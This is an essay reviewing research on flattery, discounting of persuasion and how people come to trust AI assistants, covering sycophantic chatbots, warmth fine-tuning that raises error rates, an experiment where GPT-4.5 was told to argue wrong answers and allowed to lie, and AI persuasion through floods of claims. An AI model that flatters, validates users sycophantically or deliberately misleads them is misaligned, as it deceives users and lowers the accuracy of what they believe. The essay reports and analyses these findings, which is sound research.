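People can also discount too little without knowing it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) studied obviously insincere flattery. In one experiment, described by HKUST (2010), participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. The store couldn't know how readers of a printed leaflet dressed, and it clearly wanted their business.

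Participants then rated the leaflet and the store, some with five seconds for each answer and others with as long as they liked. Those in a hurry gave far more favourable ratings, including of the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta conclude that the flattery creates an automatic favourable reaction, the *implicit attitude*, which remains even when people stop to think and form a more critical *explicit attitude*. Their conclusion goes further than Campbell and Kirmani's account, in which busy people fail to correct their first impression of a flatterer.

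In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. The first figure is close to an even split, which suggests that people who had just seen through the compliments ignored them but didn't punish the store. Three days later, the flattery seems to have been working again.

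The samples were probably small. According to HKUST, one of the studies used 55 students, and if the coupon experiment was about that size, the difference between 54% and 80% comes to about seven people. Memory could also explain the difference, since after three days people may remember a leaflet with text about them better than one without.

A third experiment makes it somewhat less likely that better memory for the leaflet explains the effect of the flattery. Participants read that the store had high prices and a limited range of clothes. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their quick reaction stayed favourable. The effect of the flattery disappeared in participants who had written about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet. Better memory wouldn't obviously explain that, but it makes sense if flattery works by giving people a good feeling about themselves that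 they would otherwise lack.

According to Chan and Sengupta's abstract, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the implicit attitude has more influential consequences than the explicit one. That seems to conflict with the response of the sunglasses customers, who rated the clerk lower. But those customers answered a questionnaire, probably with time to think, so they may have had a warmer first reaction that nobody measured. A clerk who is physically present is also a more obvious target for irritation than a leaflet.

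In these experiments, people's liking for a store persisted after they recognised the tactic, but nobody tested whether they believed the store's claims more. A user who dismisses "wonderful draft" as flattery might therefore still find the assistant more pleasant than its rivals, while checking its budget total as carefully as ever. If the effect carries over to AI assistants, it would affect which assistant people use more than which answers they accept.

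### Whether discounting wears off

The delay in the coupon experiment resembles what Hovland and colleagues called the *sleeper effect*, which psychologists have studied since the Second World War. Hovland's team showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. This is odd because persuasion normally fades. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the explanations that followed and combines the results of 72 data sets.

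Hovland's group first thought that people forget the unreliable source and remember the message. Later experiments ruled out the simple version of this idea, because participants could still name the source when their opinions shifted. So Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between source and message weakens. If so, the charity worker could remember that the assistant flatters everyone, and also remember that the application is strong, without connecting that judgement to the assistant.

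Decades later, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues ran 17 experiments and found the effect mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. They argued that the two act like opposing messages, and that the later one loses its force sooner.

The table shows how much people's agreement with a message changed over time in Kumkale and Albarracín's analysis. The changes are in standard deviations (d), and researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

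| What people received | Change in agreement over time (d) |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to discount it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| A reason to discount that came after the message, when people were able and motivated to think about it | +0.25 |

On average, people who had a reason to discount a message moved towards its position no faster than people who had never seen it, so the general claim that discounting wears off is too strong. The advantage of credible sources did shrink, because their messages became less persuasive while discounted messages stayed about as persuasive as before. Discounting clearly wore off only under the conditions in the last row.

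The discounting was also incomplete from the start. Immediately after reading, people with a reason to doubt the message still agreed with it more than people who hadn't seen it (d = 0.19), and the gap was larger at the later test (d = 0.30). Kumkale and Albarracín looked for but found no sign of a boomerang effect, in which a distrusted source pushes people away from its own conclusion. So while the sunglasses customers judged the clerk too harshly, people judging a message from a doubtful source tend to leave it some influence. That can be sensible, since a doubtful source can still make a good argument.

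Readers who thought more carefully about a message were more prone to the sleeper effect. Mazursky and Schul gave people a message about a new type of car, followed by a disclaimer. Readers asked to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments became more persuaded over time (d = 0.59). Readers without these instructions became less persuaded, if anything (d = −0.26). Readers probably have to remember the arguments to be persuaded by them once the doubt fades.

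Reminding people that a source is unreliable may help them keep discounting its message. In a 1953 experiment, Kelman and Hovland reminded some participants of the unreliable source just before measuring their opinions again. Agreement fell by 0.21 among those participants and rose by 0.11 among the others, although neither change was statistically significant.

These studies apply only loosely to AI assistants. Most participants were university students, the first delayed test came 18 days later on average, and the reason for doubt was usually a label on the source or a disclaimer. Still, the discounting didn't wear off when people saw the reason for doubt before the content. This suggests that readers who distrust praise will keep discounting an assistant's answer, since the praise tends to come first. Doubt would be more likely to fade in someone who reads a persuasive briefing closely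 and learns only afterwards that a chatbot wrote it, and they would be better off for it if the briefing was accurate.

Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento (2017), in *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators*, describe a second kind of sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible sources become more persuasive over time. A user might notice today that an assistant's argument for a plan is weak, but next month remember only that a usually reliable assistant recommended it.

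### When recognising a tactic makes it more credible

Persuasion knowledge can also raise people's opinions of what they are reading or of who is behind it, though in the findings so far it has only lowered them. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) found this positive effect in four studies, and argues that consumers also know which tactics deserve belief.

Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) describes a study in which more than 400 consumers judged 20 sales tactics against words such as "helpful" and "dishonest". They rated promises to match competitors' prices or give a full refund as the most trustworthy. "Limited time" offers and comparisons between the product and something unrelated, such as a precious jewel, ranked near the bottom.

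Other participants saw an advertisement for headphones. One group first considered why a company might use that kind of advertisement, while the other thought about what they wanted in a pair of headphones. The first group liked the advertisement more than the second did when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used testimonials from paid actors.

These judgements make sense under Bayes' rule. A company that sells bad headphones would lose money on full refunds, so a company that offers them is more likely to sell good ones. Any company can print "limited time only", whether its headphones are good or bad, so the phrase is little evidence of quality. Grayson suggests that people may also trust price matching because it is easy to verify.

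An assistant's praise is weak evidence because it takes no effort to produce and gives the user nothing to check. Listing the budget lines with a running total is also a way of persuading the charity worker, but anyone who adds up the lines can catch a mistake. A user who thinks about why the assistant showed its working would have good reason to trust the total more. References are less certain evidence, because an invented one seems as checkable as a real one until somebody looks it up.

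The work on fair tactics also casts doubt on some of the evidence for general distrust. Researchers often bring persuasion knowledge to mind by telling participants only about the bad motives behind advertising. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) showed, in three experiments with more than 2,500 people, that such one-sided prompts can affect scepticism differently from balanced ones. Some of the distrust in this literature may therefore come from the prompts. This concern applies less to the sunglasses customers, who were reacting to a clerk.

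### When suspicion stays with the praise

No experiment here measured every possible target of discounting in the same people. *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust* (Chen, 2025) describes distrust research as fragmented across disciplines. Even within consumer psychology, one team asks about a clerk while another asks about the next day's advertisements. Any account of when suspicion spreads therefore has to compare studies that differ in many other ways.

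The studies differ most clearly in what people found out. Isaac and Grayson's participants considered a tactic, and their verdict depended on which tactic it was. Darke and Ritchie's participants had discovered a deception and came to distrust even unrelated companies. By analogy, a user who notices that an assistant praises everything should mostly disregard the praise, while one who catches it in a falsehood may disregard much more of what it says. The main exception is the sunglasses customers, who distrusted the clerk without having caught anyone in a lie, perhaps because the compliment fitted their already poor opinion of salespeople.

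Whether distrust of one assistant spreads to others may depend on what people already think of assistants as a group. Distrust could pass from one advertiser to another because people think of "advertising" as one thing with a bad reputation. Users who think of "AI" the same way might blame every assistant for the failings of one, even assistants that other companies trained differently. Users who think of assistants as separate products, some better than others, have less reason to do so.

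People also differ in how readily they see manipulation. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Johnson and Hang, 2020) reports five studies in which people strongly motivated to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't. People with more ability to make sense of their surroundings had more accurate beliefs. In signal detection terms, the motivation looks like a readiness to call things manipulation, and the ability looks like skill at telling when they are. Users who are eager to see through an assistant may therefore extend their suspicion furthest beyond the praise that prompted it.

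Selective discounting is also easier when the user can judge the claim without relying on the source. The charity worker can add up the budget in a minute, and after that the word "wonderful" hardly matters. Someone who knew nothing about tax couldn't check a claim that the charity was eligible for a particular tax relief, and would be more likely to judge it by their opinion of the assistant.

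## What users notice and learn from using assistants

A user who can't check an assistant's claim about tax has to rely on their opinion of the assistant, which comes largely from having used it before. The evidence suggests that users learn to recognise an assistant's habits, such as flattery, fairly well, though unevenly. They learn much less about how often its answers are wrong unless somebody tells them which ones were.

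### Which tactics users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Participants each read 11 scenarios based on reported incidents. Each scenario showed two replies to the same request, one with a manipulative pattern and one without, and the interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

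Nearly all of the 34 participants noticed the cruder patterns. When a chatbot added product recommendations to its advice about bedroom lighting, 31 called this manipulative. Another chatbot claimed to be a licensed counsellor, and 29 objected. But only 19 noticed that a chatbot had padded its answer to a simple coding question, and 17 noticed the flattery when a chatbot guessed that the user's IQ was in the top 1–2%. One participant, who rated her own understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would "immediately assume that the AI is right".

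The difference makes sense if people look for a motive. Shoppers know that sellers recommend products to make a sale, but nobody obviously gains from telling a user that they are clever.

Participants also missed patterns that matched what they expected of an assistant. They thought assistants were supposed to be nice, so praise seemed normal, and some mistook long-winded answers for thorough ones. Others paid little attention to the rest of an answer once they had found the information they wanted, much like Campbell and Kirmani's busy shoppers. A few doubted their own judgement more than the chatbot's. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI had no clear connection with how much they noticed.

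One scenario involved a user who had stopped taking medication and felt they were on a spiritual path. The manipulative reply congratulated the user. A participant found this "heart-warming" until she considered the other reply, which recommended talking to a doctor. She then felt deceived. In everyday use, people see only one reply and can't make this comparison.

The interviews probably made manipulation easier to recognize than it usually is, since participants were asked about it 11 times. Half of them still missed the flattery, although with only 34 people, the true figure for similar users could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Some of those who seemed to miss it may have noticed the praise and thought it harmless. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

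ChatGPT had often given one participant links that didn't match their descriptions, so she suspected that a chatbot had made up its list of academic references. She had found those errors by opening the links, but users can't test an assistant's praise that way.

### Agreement without the compliments

Users seem to find agreement more suspicious when it comes with praise. Sun and Wang (2025) ran an experiment with 224 people in which a chatbot either complimented users or stayed neutral, and either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. Adapting its position lowered trust when the chatbot also paid compliments, but raised trust when its tone was neutral. Participants apparently treated the combination as a warning but welcomed the shift in position when no compliments drew attention to it, even though the shift is a greater threat to accuracy than the compliments are.

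People may mistake agreement for impartiality. In three experiments from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots, some of which validated their views while others disputed them. Users saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

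A user who avoids a chatbot that seems biased may miss useful criticism. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments in which 807 adults estimated how likely various events were, explained their reasoning to a chatbot that either supported or criticised it, and then made a final estimate. Disagreement improved estimates that had been inaccurate. The benefit comes from having to reconsider, since a chatbot that criticises everybody gives no information about who is wrong.

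### Recognising AI writing

Frequent users can become very good at recognizing AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI writing. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text by paraphrasing it or making it sound more human. These users relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features. The majority vote makes the individual users look more accurate than they were. Five judges who were each right 93% of the time would do about as well by majority vote if their mistakes were unrelated.

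The five had no special training, and nobody told them during the task whether they were right. They had probably learned to recognize AI prose by using chatbots themselves. Someone who writes with ChatGPT sees more examples of AI prose in each session and knows that AI wrote them, but the replies aren't labeled as true or false.

People don't necessarily apply this skill unless asked. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar with 647 and 654 American adults. Participants read messages such as a job application or an apology for cancelling dinner, then gave their impressions of the sender. They judged the sender harshly if they knew that a chatbot had written the message, but as favourably as if a person had written it if they knew nothing about its origin. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious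 than anyone else, which surprised Molnar. The messages were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to be wary, whereas Russell and colleagues had told their readers what to look for.

Recognising AI writing is most useful for emails, essays and reviews, where readers might not know whether a person or an AI was the author. Someone talking to an assistant already knows that an AI wrote the answer, but that may not make them any less susceptible to it. The technology site The Decoder describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts affected people's judgements and intentions whether or not they knew that it came from an AI.

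### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on what evidence about an assistant's answers is enough for people to learn whether it is accurate.

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Half the questions were about physics and the others were about probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. Only 19% of people in a trial run got this right. (The level falls, because a rock in the canoe displaces its own weight of water, while a sunken rock displaces only its own volume.)

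Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, mostly in short text conversations, and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record of arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In every group it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant's own answers had been right twice and wrong twice. How often the adviser agreed with participants therefore couldn't explain differences in trust between the groups. This mattered because earlier research had found that people without feedback tend to trust advisers who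 confidently agree with them.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, when the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. "Feedback" means outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Setting | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had been right half the time | Adviser had always been wrong |
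|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4.5, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| Experiment 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
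| Experiment 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Feedback affected how much the 123 students in Experiment 1 relied on the adviser, but 61% still switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Some of this switching was probably guesswork, because participants felt so unsure about the fifth question that they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

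Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The track record now made no difference.

Experiment 3 was a harder test for the adviser because it argued against answers that students were nearly sure of. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and on it the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

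Half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a hint that named an answer. Hints were much less persuasive than conversation, but their track record, too, mattered only when there was feedback. The effect of the track record wasn't clearly larger in conversation. Students may therefore have learned only whether the adviser's answers were worth following, without forming anything like a relationship with it.

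### What feedback did to trust

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in AI advisers and lose it after bad experiences, rather than gain it after good ones. They seem right that trust starts high. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 won over more than 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation. But their claim that people don't gain trust after good experiences looks too strong. In Experiment 3, students relied on the adviser that had always been right far more often if they had received feedback (67%) than if they hadn't (38%), so feedback seems to have raised their trust as well as lowered it.

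The 67% also shows that a track record can teach people how far to trust an adviser in general without teaching them to spot its mistakes. These students had seen the adviser correct them on two questions where they had been confident and wrong. It was reasonable to follow it again, especially as 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. But the adviser was now wrong for the first time, and its good record made the students more likely to give up a correct answer.

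In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers. They recruited American adults online, 263 of whom received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. All 263 got feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. They responded to GPT-5's track record but hardly at all to the human advisers'. The human advisers often knew little about the question, and they sometimes defended a correct answer with nonsense, such as that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". This may have stopped them from getting credit for being right. 94% of the participants who had talked with GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI, so their reliance on it doesn't seem to have depended on mistaking it for a person.

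Some features of these experiments probably made people easier to persuade than usual. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and their conversations were short (just over a minute on average in Experiment 1). Ordinary assistants also don't usually defend wrong answers on purpose. Even when the researchers assigned GPT-4.5 the wrong answer to a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it conceded in about half of the conversations.

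Everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without it comes only from students at one American university. Five conversations in one sitting are also very different from years of use. But more experience might not solve the problem if users still didn't find out which answers were wrong.

### Doubting an answer but not the adviser

Students who received no feedback still showed some discernment. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when GPT-4.5 disagreed with these students, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints showed no such difference (25% when right and 32% when wrong), so GPT-4.5's arguments seem to have exposed some of its errors.

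Yet in the fifth conversation, these students were no less likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. They had doubted particular answers but not the adviser itself. In the grant application example, the user would reject the assistant's budget total and then trust its next calculation as much as before. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. By contrast, Darke and Ritchie's consumers had found out for certain that an advertisement had deceived them, and they became suspicious of unrelated advertisers.

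Participants' opinions of the adviser were often better calibrated than their behaviour. Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 correctly reported that the always-correct adviser made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three about equally. In Experiment 1, 61% of students followed the adviser that had always been wrong. Asked just afterwards whether they would follow its advice in real life, the students rated it only 2.5 out of 7. This is another reason not to treat stated distrust of assistants as evidence that people rely on them less.

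Participants were also poor at detecting wrong answers overall. Jones and colleagues pooled participants' first conversations with AI advisers in all four experiments and their last ones in Experiments 1, 2 and 4. When an adviser disagreed with them, participants rejected its answer 29% of the time if it was wrong and 19% if it was right. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, compared with 1.28 for the user at the start of the hundred-answers example.

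Participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on questions where they began with more confidence. When they were 90% confident, a correct answer from the adviser was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than an incorrect one. When they were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. This is discouraging because people usually ask an assistant about things they are unsure of.

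Students who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not, even though they had answered those questions more accurately before getting advice. There was weak evidence that students who viewed advertising favourably were easier to persuade, but it disappeared once Jones and colleagues corrected for the number of traits they tested.

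### Mistake or deception?

After Experiment 1, students rated how likely it was that the adviser's incorrect statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that the adviser had been deliberately instructed to mislead them. For the adviser that had always been wrong, they found the two explanations about equally likely, with average ratings of 5.7 out of 7 for honest error and 5.9 for instruction to mislead. The adviser had in fact been instructed to mislead them.

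The students had little evidence for judging the adviser. An adviser that guessed at random would give four wrong answers in a row once in 16 attempts, and an honest adviser could do so more often on questions that invite a common misconception. Students learned from the feedback that an answer was wrong, but not why.

If an assistant makes honest mistakes, its explanation may still be useful because it may contain a visible gap or contradiction. If someone has instructed it to mislead, its explanation is designed to hide the problem, so a more convincing argument is no reason to trust it more. Jones and colleagues warn that people may mistake signs of an AI working against them for innocent errors, and so be less careful than they should be.

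The users that Shi and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 blamed the chatbot and 2 blamed the user. When it made up references, 13 blamed the chatbot and 11 blamed the company. People evidently don't share one explanation of why an assistant misleads them, whereas shoppers dealing with a clerk on commission do.

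### Flattery and successful persuasion

Jones and colleagues had an AI label all 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, mathematical arguments and misleading statements, after checking that it agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In conversations where an AI adviser disagreed with the participant, flattery was the feature most strongly associated with the participant ending up agreeing with the adviser. The odds of this were 1.83 times as high when the adviser used flattery, after accounting for the other features.

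Flattery could be linked to persuasion because advisers flatter people who are already starting to agree. To reduce this effect, the researchers looked only at the adviser's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun, for example with a question or an objection. When the opening message contained flattery, the odds of persuasion were 2.49 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so friendlier participants might have attracted more of it and also been easier to persuade.

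In Chan and Sengupta's experiments, flattery changed how much people liked the source. If flattery does cause some of the difference, it can also change which answers people accept.

Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%, yet GPT-5 was highly persuasive. A user who had learned from GPT-4.5 to be wary of compliments would rarely have seen that warning sign in GPT-5.

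### How few errors a user finds

People learn to recognise an assistant's manner by using it, but use alone doesn't reliably teach them how well that manner indicates accuracy. They see the manner in every reply but notice an error only if something reveals it. Code that fails to run or a link to the wrong article reveals one within seconds. Advice about diet, investments or careers may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then other causes can obscure the result. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the assistant's changes to the application were the reason. Questions about history or a quarrel with a friend may never have a settled answer.

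Even a careful user would have trouble learning whether an assistant's answers are wrong more often when they include praise. Suppose someone asks an assistant 500 questions in a year and later finds out the correct answer to 50. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, that user will discover about five errors.

Suppose also that the assistant praises the user in 80% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, so that praise is a weak but real warning. There is about a 26% chance that no more than three of the five errors came with praise, in which case the user would see no sign of the connection. If the assistant praised the user in 60% of all its answers, right or wrong, there would be about a 34% chance that at least four of the five errors came with praise, and the user could easily conclude that praise is a warning when it isn't. To tell the two assistants apart with any confidence,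 the user would have to find dozens of errors and count how often praise came with correct answers.

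## Whether style tells a checker anything about accuracy

Researchers, unlike ordinary users, can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and see which replies are wrong. This lets them estimate cue validity, the strength of the association between a style cue and error. For most habits that annoy users, that association is weak or unmeasured.

### What a weak cue is good for

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It flatters the user in 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones.

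| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 120 | 320 | 440 | 27.3% |
| Plain answers | 80 | 480 | 560 | 14.3% |
| All answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20.0% |

A flattering answer is almost twice as likely to be wrong as a plain one. A checker with time for 100 answers would find about 27 errors by checking only flattering ones and about 20 by picking answers at random, so it makes sense to check the flattering ones first.

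Nearly three-quarters of these answers are right, so it doesn't make sense to reject them unchecked. A user who rejected them all would make 400 mistakes, losing 320 right answers and still accepting 80 wrong ones among the others. Accepting every answer would lead to only 200. Rejecting them all is better only if a missed error does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection (320 ÷ 120).

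If the assistant also flattered the user in 60% of its right answers, 120 of 600 flattering answers would be wrong, and so would 80 of 400 plain ones. Both error rates are 20%, so flattery would not help a user judge whether an answer was right. But 120 of the 200 errors would still come with flattery, as in the table. A user who mainly remembers the errors would form the same impression of flattery in both cases.

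A cue also becomes less useful as an assistant improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and flattery appeared at the same rates as in the table, 3.0% of flattering answers would be wrong, compared with 1.3% of plain ones. A checker would find about three errors in 100 flattering answers, one more than in 100 answers chosen at random.

Few studies measure cue validity in exactly this form. Most compare one model with another, or the same model under different instructions. These comparisons can show which assistant to trust less without showing which of its answers to check.

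### Warmth

The best-known evidence that a friendly manner is associated with error comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They further trained (fine-tuned) five models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

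Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9 points). The increases given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, are well above this average.

An increase of 7.43 points in the error rate would make warmth a fairly weak cue. Suppose the original model is wrong 15% of the time and the warm one 22.4%, and a reader sees equal numbers of answers from each. About 60% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones would be warm, a smaller difference than in the flattery table. Someone who used only the warm model would get even less from the cue, because nearly all its answers would be warm.

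The user's message may be a better guide to accuracy than the assistant's style. When users said they were sad while asking a question, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Wrong beliefs also raised the original models' error rates. Users can't tell that their belief is wrong, but they can notice that they stated one and ask again without it.

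Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone didn't seem to explain the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three models on several versions of them, including one with warm replies and one with ChatGPT's original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. For example, a small Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version.

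The table shows scores on the kinds of test that both teams used, where higher is better. The honesty test measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure from a prompt.

| Model and test | Before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misconceptions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama, honesty | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
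| Llama, medicine | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, honesty | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, medicine | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, misconceptions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek, general knowledge | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, medicine | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

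The warm version did worse than the original wording in four of the twelve comparisons and better in seven. If warmth itself caused the errors, the warm version should have done worse in most of the comparisons.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't run the cold training on their two smallest models, and small models are probably the easiest to damage with any further training. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues worked with small models and also found some harm from warmth. When they trained on a smaller set of examples matched to the tests, a uniformly warm tone lowered the honesty scores of all three models (from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama). A tone that varied with the subject scored higher on that test each time.

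They also tried simply instructing models to be warm. GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score fell from 0.732 to 0.620. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 0.390 to 0.646, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it reason, but its score on medical reasoning halved. A user who learned from one assistant that warm answers are less reliable could be wrong about another assistant, or about the same assistant on a different subject.

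### Many claims at once

Large numbers of claims can persuade people, though most wouldn't think of an answer full of facts and figures as rhetoric. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

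Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. The facts instruction moved opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also made the model's claims less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under the facts instruction and fewer than 10 under the others, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

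The team also estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive settings combined would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is a rise from roughly one inaccurate claim per conversation to between six and seven.

The inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasive training doesn't have to reduce accuracy, either. Fine-tuning some models on successful conversations made their claims about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more evidence may run out of good evidence.

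*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims also predicted how persuasive human debaters were. Making many checkable claims is therefore an old tactic that a machine can use faster, and persuasion knowledge may be a poor defence against it. Shoppers have reason to trust claims that are easy to verify, such as promises to match prices, but that reasoning fails if the claims come faster than anyone can check them.

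The finding applies most directly to an assistant that is arguing for something. In most everyday conversations, nobody has told the assistant to change the user's mind, and a long list of facts in reply to a neutral question may be sound. The warning sign is many specific claims that all support one side. Readers can also act on this cue more easily than on warmth, because they can look up each claim.

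### Confidence and length

Users rely on confident answers, but that doesn't make confidence a sign of accuracy or of error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much readers could tell from an assistant's explanation. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

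The researchers scored the estimates by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. Readers, who had a whole explanation to go on, scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Someone who knew only whether an answer in the 1,000-answer table was flattering would do at least as well, scoring 0.60.

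The probabilities that the models assigned to possible answers were more informative than their wording, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. Users normally see only the wording, which gave little hint of those probabilities.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and opened them with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They spread these styles evenly across the questions, so neither tone nor length was related to accuracy. Readers still gave higher estimates to answers that sounded surer and to longer explanations. The long explanations scored 0.54 and the bare statements of confidence 0.57, so the extra text raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors.

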